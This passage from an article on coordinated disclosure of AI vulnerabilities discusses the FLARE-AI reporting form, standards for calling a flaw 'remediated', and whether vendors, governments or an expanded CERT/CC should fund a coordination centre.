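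Those attempts would test only the original attack. FLARE-AI has a field for steps to reproduce a flaw, and its connections can pass on a status such as "remediated", but the paper sets no standard for using that word. A coordinator could ask each vendor to state what it changed, how many attempts it made and which variations it tried. If Anthropic and LayerX had agreed on such a test in January 2026, readers could learn much more from the words "Patch failed".

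### Who would pay for coordination?

FLARE-AI is open-source and stores little, so the form should be cheap to run. Checking reports, finding the right contacts and chasing vendors that don't reply are more expensive. In their summary of the 34-author proposal, Longpre and Appel don't say who would pay for this work.

Vendors benefit most from a reporting centre and could fund it according to their size. However, a centre that depended on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for money might hesitate to publish when one of them missed a deadline. Small companies may be unable to afford even the software connection, so FLARE-AI's designers worry that larger organisations will get more out of machine-readable reports.

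Governments could pay instead, as the US government does for the institute that runs CERT/CC. After the export controls on Fable 5, AI companies may be wary of sending early reports to a centre that answers to the government, and a Chinese developer would have more reasons to refuse. Funding from several governments and many vendors would make the centre less dependent on any one of them, but would take longer to arrange.

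Expanding an existing coordinator would be quicker than founding a new one. CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks that affected eight AI services, and Longpre and colleagues see closer integration with such bodies as an important opportunity. A modest grant could pay for a few specialists there to handle AI flaws shared across vendors for two years. They could record how many vendors replied and how long repairs took, which would help later funders roughly estimate the cost of a full centre.
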